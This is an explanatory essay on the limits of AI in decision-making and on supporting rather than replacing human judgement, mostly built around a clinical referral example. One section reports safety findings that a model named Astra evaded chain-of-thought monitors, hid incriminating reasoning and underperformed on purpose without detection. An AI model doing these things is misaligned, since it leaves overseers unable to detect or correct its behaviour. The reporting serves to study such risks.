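# The limits of AI in decision-making, and the case for supporting human judgement rather than replacing it

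## Supporting a decision and replacing the person who makes it

Decision support is the use of a computer system to inform, question or organise a decision that a person makes. Doctors, judges, benefit officers and air traffic controllers all work with such systems. Many of the newer ones produce a prediction or a recommendation, where older ones produced records. Replacement means that the system's output settles the case, whether or not a person formally signs it. People in medicine, law and computer science disagree about which of the two an institution should want. One position holds that AI should help people decide but should not decide for them, partly because such systems are limited in what they can know and partly because someone has to weigh values and answer for the result. Its defenders have to address experiments in which people with AI advice often did worse than the AI alone.

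The same software can support a decision-maker or replace one, depending on how it is used. A program that estimates the risk of cancer supports a doctor who reads the estimate, examines the patient and then decides, but it replaces a doctor who just passes the estimate on. Breaking a decision into its parts helps show what the second doctor has handed over to the program.

### The parts of a decision

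A decision has at least five parts. Someone gathers facts, predicts the results of each option, weighs the possible outcomes, chooses, and then answers for the choice by explaining it to the people it affected, hearing their complaints and correcting mistakes.

*From Data to Knowledge to Action* (2020) describes a pipeline from data to predictive models to decision analysis. Technical accounts tend to leave out this last step, which weighs the costs and benefits of each action, including waiting to collect more information. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, whose argument *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) restates, treat prediction as one input to a decision, which also needs a set of possible actions and a judgement about how good or bad each result would be. When prediction becomes cheaper, organisations use more of it, and the value of the judgement that goes with it changes.

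Yates and Potworowski give a finer division, with ten "cardinal decision issues". Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, builds on their list to say what good decision support should do. Some of the issues arise before anyone looks at the facts, such as whether a decision is needed, who will make it and how, and what resources to spend on it. Others arise after the choice, such as getting other people to accept it. Only two of the ten concern prediction (which outcomes could follow from an action, and which would). Yates and Potworowski call the second of these "judgement", while the economists use that word for weighing payoffs. This report uses it in the economists' sense wherever the difference matters.

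### A patient with a 4% chance of disease

Suppose a doctor must either refer a patient for further tests or send her home, and a model puts her chance of having the disease at 4%. The model is well calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the patients to whom it gives that estimate have the disease. Let R be how many times worse a missed case is than a needless referral.

If the doctor refers her, the possible harm is a needless referral, which counts as 1 unit and occurs with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of disease. If the doctor sends her home, the possible harm is a missed case, which counts as R units and occurs with probability p. Referral is the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + R).

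Whether a doctor should refer a patient with a 4% chance of being ill depends on R, the harm of missing an illness divided by the harm of referring a well patient. If R is 50, the threshold for referral is 1/51, or about 2%, and the doctor refers her. If R is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and she goes home. Of a thousand patients like her, 40 are ill and 960 are well, so referring everybody does 960 units of harm. Referring nobody does 40 × 50 = 2,000 units if R is 50 and 40 × 10 = 400 if R is 10. The two options do equal harm when R is 24. The patient and the prediction are the same in both cases, and the doctor would still have to choose R if the model were more accurate.

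Thresholds of this kind are in daily use. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence guideline on suspected cancer sets out criteria meant to pick out patients whose risk is at least 3%. Cruz and Korthauer (2025), in *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients*, calculate that this threshold treats a missed cancer as 32.3 times worse than unnecessary diagnostic procedures. Under that guideline, the patient with a 4% risk gets her referral. Individuals vary much more than guidelines do. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, explain that a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They guess that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%. R therefore ranges from 9 down to 1.5, a sixfold difference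 between patients who might have identical test results. Doctors differ too. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices*, which compares scores for detecting ovarian cancer before surgery, notes that the threshold for sending a patient to a specialist depends largely on the individual physician's discretion.

The choice of R can determine whether a predictive tool is worth using. Cruz and Korthauer examined a blood test that uses machine learning to detect many types of cancer, with data on 5,461 patients whose doctors had already referred them. At the 3% threshold, they estimated that the test would avoid about 18,000 unnecessary referrals per 100,000 patients, after subtracting the harm of the cancers it missed (with a wide uncertainty range, from about 4,000 to 31,000). At a threshold of 2% or lower, the best policy for the group as a whole was to ignore the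 test and refer everyone, even though the test was just as accurate.

Software with R written into it can refer patients with no doctor in the room, so the arithmetic does not prove that a person must judge each case. The guideline group has already done something close to this for a whole health service, by fixing one trade-off in advance for everybody. But any system that outputs "refer" or "do not refer" contains some value of R, even if nobody chose one. A programmer who leaves the cut-off at 50%, a common default, in effect treats a missed cancer as exactly as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues doubt that many men would agree.

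### The roles an AI system can have

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale of how much of a decision people hand to a computer. Most later writers use its vocabulary or react against it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

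The table sets six roles in rough order of how much they take over, with the referral clinic as the example.

| Role of the system | In the referral clinic | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Collects the patient's earlier results and displays a 4% risk | 1 for the choice itself, higher for gathering and analysing facts |
| Criticising a person's own proposal | The doctor enters "no referral"; the system lists the evidence for and against it | None |
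| Recommending | Displays "refer" | 4, or 5 if it books the appointment on approval |
| Sorting cases | Ranks the waiting patients, or closes the low-risk files | Differs from patient to patient |
| Deciding subject to veto | Books the referral unless the doctor cancels within a day | 6 |
| Deciding alone | Books or refuses the referral | 7 to 10 |

Two rows fit the scale badly. The critic has no place on it, because from level 2 upwards the machine produces the options. Miller illustrates the critic's role with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, whether confident or not. Prudence asks what you propose to do and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. When Miller described the pair in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, which is evidence of one audience's taste, not of which friend leads to better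 decisions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) provides some evidence on decision quality, from a controlled experiment comparing a Prudence-style tool with ordinary recommendations. People using the tool made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often, but rejected good advice slightly more often. Miller recommends Prudence's approach not for every decision, but for infrequent ones with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

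Sorting is also hard to classify as support or replacement, and its effect is easy to underrate. A program that ranks a waiting list makes no recommendations and refuses nobody. But if the clinic only ever reaches the first fifty names, the ranking decides the outcome for everyone below them without a doctor looking at their files.

A single level for a whole system also hides differences between its functions. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore assigned levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can fully automate the first two and leave the third entirely to a person. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of software that finds students in need of help, so that teachers can focus on why a student is struggling and what to do about it.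 The survey also criticises the studies it describes for testing only levels 4 and 5, where the user can only accept or reject a recommendation. Much of the research on "AI-assisted decisions" is therefore about one narrow form of assistance.

More recent scales are shorter and state the division of labour more directly. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers let AI act on its own, has five levels. At the level called decision support, the AI suggests while the developer decides and acts; two levels up, the AI decides and acts while the developer keeps an optional veto. The study tests whether several considerations, including accountability ("Am I responsible if it fails?"), predict how much developers hand over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) deals with agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and defines each level by the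 user's remaining role. A "consultant" contributes expertise and preferences while the agent does most of the work. An "observer" can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. These terms are hard to apply to agents, because a long task contains hundreds of small choices and no single moment at which a person could decide. The paper leaves open how an agent should detect which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

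### Where support ends

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) distinguishes a human decision-maker whom an AI helps from an AI decision-maker whom humans help, a distinction that the ten levels blur. A clerk who types an applicant's details into a form and passes on the resulting score is helping an AI decision-maker, though her job title and signature suggest that she makes the decision.

The line between support and replacement has to depend on what happens in practice. Two hospitals might install the same referral software at level 4, where the system suggests and a person decides and signs. In one, a doctor spends fifteen minutes with the patient, reads the estimate and the grounds for it, and may depart from it without asking anyone. In the other, an administrator spends eighteen seconds on each case, sees only the recommendation, and has to justify every departure in writing. The formal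 arrangement is the same, but in the second hospital the software in practice decides the cases. The administrator provides only nominal oversight, which means a human approves the recommendations but seldom changes the outcome.

Counting overrides, the cases where a person departs from the system's recommendation, is an ambiguous measure of real control. Overrides may be rare because nobody is checking, or because the recommendations are good and a careful person keeps agreeing with them. The person has real control if she would probably have noticed a wrong recommendation and could have acted on it. That takes time, competence, authority and some view of the case that does not come from the system. Control is still a matter of degree, and the same doctor may decide for herself on Monday morning and approve recommendations without checking them on Friday afternoon. The labels "supporting"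 and "replacing" therefore apply better to an arrangement over many cases than to a single decision. Laws that require human involvement have their own definitions, which do not always match this distinction.

Support can turn into replacement without anyone ordering it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking over part of it. One way this happens is through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when correct information contradicts it. Miller treats this bias as a common cause of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations. Under-reliance means rejecting correct ones, and a common cause is distrust of advice because it came from a machine. In either case, he argues, people often fix on one hypothesis and stop looking for others. It is unclear how far expertise protects against automation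 bias. Among the level 4 studies in the 2025 survey, some found the bias in domain experts and some did not.

### Two standards for a useful system

Even real support may not improve decisions. Researchers judge it by two standards. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, sometimes called complementarity, means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70% of cases, the software alone in 85%, and the two together in 80%. There is augmentation of ten percentage points but no synergy, and if accuracy were all that counted, the hospital would do better to use the software alone.

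Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, an automated pooling of experiments on people working with generative AI, measure both in the same way. They take the difference in average performance between the combination and its comparison, divide it by the spread of the scores, and correct for small samples. For augmentation the comparison is the human alone; for synergy it is whichever of the two did better alone. On average they found augmentation and a shortfall where synergy should have been, the same pattern as in the team's earlier *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). (Usage is not uniform. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* applies "augmentation" to how much an AI contributes to a human decision, whether or not the decision gets any better.)

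Both standards assume that performance can be scored. The referral clinic can check afterwards who was ill, so it can measure whether doctor and software together predict illness better than either alone. There is no such check for R. If the software predicts illness better than the doctor, that is strong evidence about the 4%, but it doesn't help settle whether a missed case should be given a weight of 50 or 10.

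Arguments for leaving decisions with people are of two kinds, based on knowledge and on values. The first is that a person can know something decisive about a case that is missing from the system's data or that its designers did not foresee. The second is that people should weigh the outcomes and answer for the choice, however good the system's predictions are.

The first family of arguments is older than current AI. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), on air traffic control, argued that no automation or designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, so the operator's experience and judgement will still be needed. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes the argument testable. It holds that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm feasible in a given setting, which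 a person might do even while performing worse than the algorithm on average.

In the clinic, the first family of arguments is about p and the second is mostly about R. A doctor who learns that two of a patient's sisters had the disease has reason to put the chance above 4%, and a new field in the database could give the software the same information. If a patient would rather live with the risk than go through the tests, her doctor has a different R to work with. The software could ask her about that preference or estimate it from similar patients, but people who argue from values would ask who agreed to use the estimate in place of her answer.

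## Arguments about what AI systems can know

A person sometimes knows a decisive fact that a formula does not take into account. For example, a doctor may learn that two of her patient's sisters had the suspected disease, a fact that the referral software lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula's estimate. Situations like this are now called broken-leg cases.

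People who argue that AI systems cannot know enough to decide alone point to other limits. A system may predict the wrong thing, face cases unlike those it was trained on, produce confident falsehoods, or reach its results by steps that nobody can inspect. How much each limit counts against replacing human judgement depends on whether better models would remove it and whether human experts share it.

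### Facts missing from the record

Meehl's book argued that formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians. He offered the broken leg as an exception, not as a general defence of human intuition. The example is convincing because the doctor can see the fracture on an X-ray and because people with fresh fractures hardly ever go to the cinema. A clinician's hunch that a patient "doesn't look right" is harder to verify and a less reliable guide to what the patient will do.

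The example also helps answer an older objection to using statistics on individuals. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport complained that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that the group's figure leaves out whatever is special about one person, but frequencies can still be useful for individuals. The broken leg puts the professor in a smaller group, people with his habits and a fresh fracture, who almost never go to the cinema. The patient with two affected sisters also belongs to a smaller group, and researchers could estimate that group's risk from a large enough database.

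More computing power cannot recover a fact that is missing from the record, but some of what software misses today is easy to add. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose measurements are the same at one moment, although one is recovering and ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A model that uses only that moment's data makes the same prediction for both, while a model that uses the whole series of measurements can tell them apart. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, widen the record further because they can process a doctor's free-text notes, including a sentence about the sisters.

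Somebody still has to notice the fact and write it down. Patients tell doctors things they don't want on file, and a doctor may not realise that a passing remark matters until she sees a test result a week later.

Doctors also overlook decisive facts, including some that are in the record. According to Sokol and colleagues, most diagnostic errors come from poor synthesis of information under time pressure and uncertainty, and few from a lack of medical knowledge. The two most common faults are anchoring (sticking to a first impression despite later evidence) and premature closure (reaching a conclusion before considering all the evidence). Both seem to affect doctors at every level of experience and appear to be more common in experts. A program that processes all forty pages of a patient's notes may pick up something that a hurried doctor skipped. The argument from missing facts therefore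 supports combining what the doctor knows with what the software has. It supports an override only when the doctor really knows a decisive fact that the software lacks, and experiments must establish how well people recognise such facts.

### A measurable stand-in for the real target

Software that has every relevant fact about a patient can still predict the wrong thing. Some American health systems use programs to find patients who need extra care. Nobody can measure need directly, so designers pick a proxy, a measurable quantity for the system to predict instead. In one widely used program, the proxy was the cost of a patient's care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that this choice disadvantaged Black patients, who had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, attributes the failure to racial differences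 in the use of health care, which made cost a systematically misleading guide to need.

Predicting spending more accurately would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a hospital and receives $8,000 of care in a year, while the other lives two hours away, can't easily take time off work, and receives $5,000. A program that predicted spending perfectly would still rank the first patient above the second.

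Przegalinska argues that the case calls for better proxies and audits for bias, and that it does not count against algorithmic support as such. She is right about this program, since its designers could have used measures of illness instead. Other decisions have no clearly better measure to train on. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection, and the current criteria for diagnosing it in children require a suspected or confirmed infection. Sokol and colleagues point out that "suspected" in practice means a physician ordered a microbiological test, and that physicians order too many of these tests. A program trained on such diagnoses would partly learn physicians' test-ordering habits. Human experts wrote this proxy into the definition of the disease by international consensus.

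The proxy is very often the expert's own decision. Sokol and colleagues explain that developers train models to imitate doctors because this gives them a clear quantity to optimise and a way to compare the model with experts. "Accuracy" then means agreement with doctors. Sokol and colleagues put the rate of diagnostic error at 1–2% in visual specialties such as radiology and dermatology, and at around 15% in many other areas of medicine. If doctors had mislabelled 15% of the cases, a model that reproduced every label would score 100% but be wrong about the same 15% of patients.

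A person can question a bad proxy. A nurse who knows the patient who lives two hours away can say that the list is in the wrong order. A capable language model can also list reasons why spending is a poor measure of illness, but the health system has to ask it to, and then has to change the target. People are not always good at questioning proxies either. Przegalinska notes that performance metrics, which people design and enforce, often crowd out attention to the values an organisation was supposed to serve.

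### Cases unlike the training data

A statistical model learns from past cases, and its measured accuracy holds for new cases only as far as they resemble the old ones. Researchers call a difference between the old and new cases "distribution shift". For example, many findings about adults with sepsis do not carry over to children, who themselves fall into six physiologically distinct groups. A model that works well on an adult ward may therefore be unreliable in a children's hospital.

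A subtler mismatch can arise within a single hospital. Sokol and colleagues report that developers commonly treat a laboratory result as available to the model from the moment a nurse takes the sample, even though the result arrives later. The model looks accurate on stored data because it uses results that it would not yet have at the bedside. A larger model trained in the same way would have the same fault, which developers can find by testing the system on patients in real time.

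Some mistakes that look like failures on unfamiliar cases disappear with better models, so they are not permanent limits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three. Training text might contain few questions like this, but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spells the word letter by letter and reaches the right answer, one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting single letters awkward, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the error was probably a model poorly suited to the task.

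Broader training reduces the number of unfamiliar cases but does not eliminate them, because diseases, treatments and populations change after training ends. The National Research Council's point that no designer can foresee every situation still holds. It supports keeping a person in place who might notice that a case is strange, but does not show that this person will handle it well. A doctor trained to treat adults also struggles with a sick infant, and organisations full of experts can fail to notice that anything is unusual. Przegalinska cites Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which traced how routine and institutional culture kept people from recognising that something was going wrong.

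### Confident mistakes

A doctor can allow for an unreliable adviser who admits to being unsure, but language models often give no such warning. A "hallucination" is a plausible false statement that a model produces with apparent confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

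Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They compare producing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and label a statement "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Let m be the share of statements that this method sorts wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

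2m − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about half a per cent. Training normally keeps δ small. The error rate is therefore roughly twice m or more, and m is large wherever the facts follow no pattern, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date of birth.

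The proof implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, and it appears in thousands of documents. A private person's birthday might appear in one obituary, and a patient's rare combination of illnesses is probably about as scarce in the training text.

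In the second stage of training, developers adjust the model to give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from learning to say "I don't know" at this stage. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who select models by their scores will tend to select models that guess.

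Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If t is the confidence required to answer, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points when t is 90%. A model that is 80% likely to be right would on average gain 0.8 points from right answers and lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points from wrong ones, so it should decline to answer. This is another form of the referral threshold, because someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done in real use, but they think that would be impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They settle for thresholds that may be arbitrary as long as they are explicit.

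Researchers disagree about whether better models will stop hallucinating. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible if declining to answer doesn't count as a hallucination. The second matters more to doctors, who need to know which answers to check but can manage without software that answers every question.

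Evidence is mixed on whether models can supply that warning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after the second. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests this is because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so training rewards a confident tone even when the model has little basis for its answer. If that is right, much of the problem comes from how developers train and grade models, which they could change.

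Good calibration would still not be enough. If 4% of the clinic's patients have the disease, software that assigns every patient a risk of 4% is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use its estimates to work out who is ill.

People bluff too, and Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who guess in exams, though they add that people learn the value of admitting doubt once they leave school and face the consequences of their mistakes. Either kind of bluff easily misleads listeners. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe experiments in which mock jurors found confident witnesses more credible, and in which people discounted misplaced confidence only after they had some experience of it. A doctor who works with the same colleague for years learns how often he is right when he sounds certain.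 She can learn the same about software if someone records its errors and the developer doesn't replace it every few months.

### Reasoning that users cannot inspect

If a doctor can't rely on the tone of an answer, she might want to check the reasoning behind it. She can do this with some tools, such as a risk score that adds up points for age and test results, because she can redo the sum by hand. But a deep neural network calculates with millions or billions of learned numbers, and seeing them would not explain the answer to her.

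Language models seemed to offer a partial way round this, because many now write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers use these texts to watch for misbehaviour, and they call the ease of doing so "monitorability". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

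These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and the company found no sign of messages concealed inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. None of these results show whether a doctor could follow the grounds for a referral. They do count against the assumption that models become less opaque as they improve, since Astra is more capable and better behaved than Sol but harder to monitor.

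The design of future models could make this worse. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the prospect that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. The experts' fear is a forecast, and companies could still choose to keep their models' reasoning readable.

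Human experts can't always explain their judgements either. A radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow worried her, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that moved her. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that this opacity differs from that of AI, because human experts in a field share a framework of concepts and standards, so a colleague can usually reconstruct part of the reasoning even when the expert hasn't explained it. Software, however, is easier to test. A hospital can run the same patient through it a thousand times, changing her age or postcode each time, to see what affects the estimate. A doctor couldn't repeat an assessment that many times, and she would remember her earlier answers. Przegalinska cites a related argument by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) that people can challenge formal systems in new ways because they can examine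 the systems' logic. Outsiders can do this only if the system's owner lets them.

### Calculation and judgement

Some philosophers think lists of technical limits miss the main problem. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes "reckoning" from "judgement". Reckoning is manipulating symbols without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement, which Smith defines more broadly than economists do, is dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and that fits the situation. A system capable of judgement would have to direct its thought at the world itself, tell objects apart from representations of them, distinguish the actual from the merely possible or impossible, and care about the difference. Smith does not claim that only humans could ever do this, but he argues that no current or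 proposed approach to AI comes near it. He also argues that people should use reckoning systems only where they will take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data involved.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar case about language models in particular. They divide human judgement into seven stages and describe a "fault line" between people and models at each. A model starts from text rather than perception, and it splits that text into chunks rather than taking in a situation. It has statistical associations instead of memories and concepts. It has no motives, no causal model of the world, no ability to monitor its own uncertainty, and no values at stake in the answer. They coin the word "Epistemia" for what happens when people rely on such systems and a plausible answer replaces the work of evaluating a claim, giving users the feeling of knowing without that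 work.

At least one of the seven claims is too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "entirely" lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and that their expressions of doubt are only strings of words. But Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is likely to be correct. Even if this is not self-awareness, developers can use it as a signal of uncertainty to train models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong.

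Differences in process also don't show which process gives better answers. Doctors trust a thermometer over a hand on the forehead, although the thermometer has no causal model of fever and no stake in the patient's recovery. Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that Epistemia persists even when a system is accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. Their claim is therefore about the effect on the user, and it is strongest where the user's own evaluation is the only safeguard. A doctor who has stopped weighing evidence will not notice when the software is wrong. Skipping the evaluation matters less if there is another safeguard, such as an audit of every hundredth case.

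Przegalinska argues that critics compare real machines with an idealised picture of human judgement. She is responding to the management scholar Dariusz Jemielniak, who argues that AI erodes the rationality of organisations, but her objection also applies to Smith. Real organisations often react to errors by adjusting their behaviour within existing rules without questioning the rules, as Argyris and Schön documented in 1978. Bureaucratic categories can lead people to overlook context, and hierarchy can keep experts who know better from speaking up. She concludes that the useful comparison is between people working with software and people working without it, and that the evidence on this is mixed.

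Smith concedes that people often fall short of his ideal, but takes comfort that they still notice when they do. This is a weak argument for putting a person in charge of a particular decision, because it doesn't tell us how often that person exercises judgement in Smith's sense, or what happens when they don't. Przegalinska's reply that people reason badly is also incomplete, because it does not show that software reasons better.

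Smith also gives no test for which tasks need judgement. Thomas Hobbes thought all reasoning was reckoning, and a utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, could regard even moral choice as a very hard calculation. In the referral clinic, estimating the 4% looks like a task for reckoning, while deciding how bad a missed case would be for this patient looks more like a task for judgement.

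### When to defer to a more reliable system

Even if the software is known to estimate risk more reliably than the doctor, she still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem for human experts. Linda Zagzebski, adapting an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that a recognised authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than add to them, a view known as preemption. Lange sets out a version for AI, in which a user should let a reliable system's output replace her own reasons for or against a claim.

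The main argument for preemption is the software's track record. Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the doctor, working alone, is right about 750. If each case has two possible answers and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 300 patients, and the software will be right about 225 of those. A doctor who sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements loses about 112 right answers and gains about 38, so she is right about 825 patients instead of the 900 she would get right by always deferring. Siding with herself in any random share of the disagreements lowers her accuracy. The argument is sound as long as she cannot tell which 75 of the 300 disagreements are the ones where she is right.

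Lange raises three objections to preemption and argues that each is stronger against AI than against human experts. First, an authority may not have considered all the reasons available to a layperson, and users are tempted to assume that software with a good statistical record has already taken theirs into account. Second, deference can trap people inside a community with bad standards. AI systems make this worse because they shape what users see and show none of the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation or incoherence. Third, a person who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output ends up with a belief she can't support. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the case the system weighed most heavily.

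The worry about overlooked reasons repeats the broken-leg case and challenges the assumption behind the track-record argument. The worry about corrupt communities applies better to a chatbot or a news feed than to a risk score for one disease. A defender of preemption can answer the example of the doctor with an unsupported belief by saying that the system's record gives her a reason for it. She still doesn't understand the case, which matters if she has to explain the decision to the patient or spot an error.

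Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output is a weighty reason that the user considers together with her own. In its precise form, the view tells a user to defer by default and to withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
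- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than it first appears, because the doctor defers outside the four situations. Three of them (domain mismatch, known errors and conflicting authorities) concern whether the system deserves trust on this question, and a defender of preemption could accept them as limits on who counts as an authority. Only the condition about novel evidence allows the doctor to use their own view of the patient, so the two positions differ mostly on that condition.

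This condition is also the easiest to abuse. Lange's wording requires the doctor to have a reason that the system plausibly missed, but does not require the reason to be strong. Almost any doctor who has met the patient can find one. Suppose that she recognises 30 genuine broken legs among the software's 100 mistakes and overrides it each time. The number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 930. If she also sees broken legs in 60 cases where the software was right, the number falls to 870, which is worse than if she had never overridden it. The condition helps only if more than half of her overrides are correct, and it can allow the overconfidence that preemption was meant to prevent.

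But counting all errors equally is too simple for the clinic. Suppose a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless referral. Doctors who refer patients the software would send home then do more good than harm on average if more than one in eleven of those patients has the condition. To justify sending home patients the software would refer, they must be right more than ten times in eleven. A hospital could therefore let doctors add referrals freely but require much stronger evidence before they cancel one. Lange's conditions don't distinguish between these two kinds of override.

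Another repair is to give the system the new evidence. Lange suggests that a user who has a reason the system overlooked could ask for an updated assessment, which would give the sisters' illness its proper weight in the estimate. This works well for a risk score with a field for family history, but it is less safe with a chatbot. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that the people who rate answers in training prefer responses that agree with them, so a doctor who types in her doubts may get a second opinion that only repeats them.

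Lange himself expects that few current systems meet the requirements for deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their area, continuing checks on reliability, and some means for users to detect when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks that narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close. He also claims an advantage for the total evidence view that does not depend on any moral premise: someone has to be there to notice when deference should stop. The same arithmetic limits this advantage, because a person who notices badly can do more harm than one who isn't there. (Lange adds that his view would help experts keep their skills, which is a matter for trials in working clinics.)

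### Justified belief without transparency

Lange's conditions require evidence about how reliable a system is, and computational reliabilism is a theory of what that evidence looks like. The philosopher Juan Durán developed it from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that, under computational reliabilism, a person is justified in accepting the output of a computational process as adequate for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. No one has to be able to follow the steps, so a doctor can be justified in believing the 4% even if no one could explain how the software got it.

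Ferrario and colleagues replace transparency with three kinds of indicator that a process is reliable. Technical indicators include its accuracy, its typical errors and how it copes with changed conditions. Scientific indicators concern whether the task makes sense, including whether the system predicts the right thing or a poorly motivated proxy, whether anyone has tested it outside the place where it was built, and whether it expresses uncertainty in a way users can act on. Social indicators include audits, incident reports, staff training and open criticism by other experts. A program that predicted health costs with perfect accuracy would do well on the technical indicators but fail the scientific ones.

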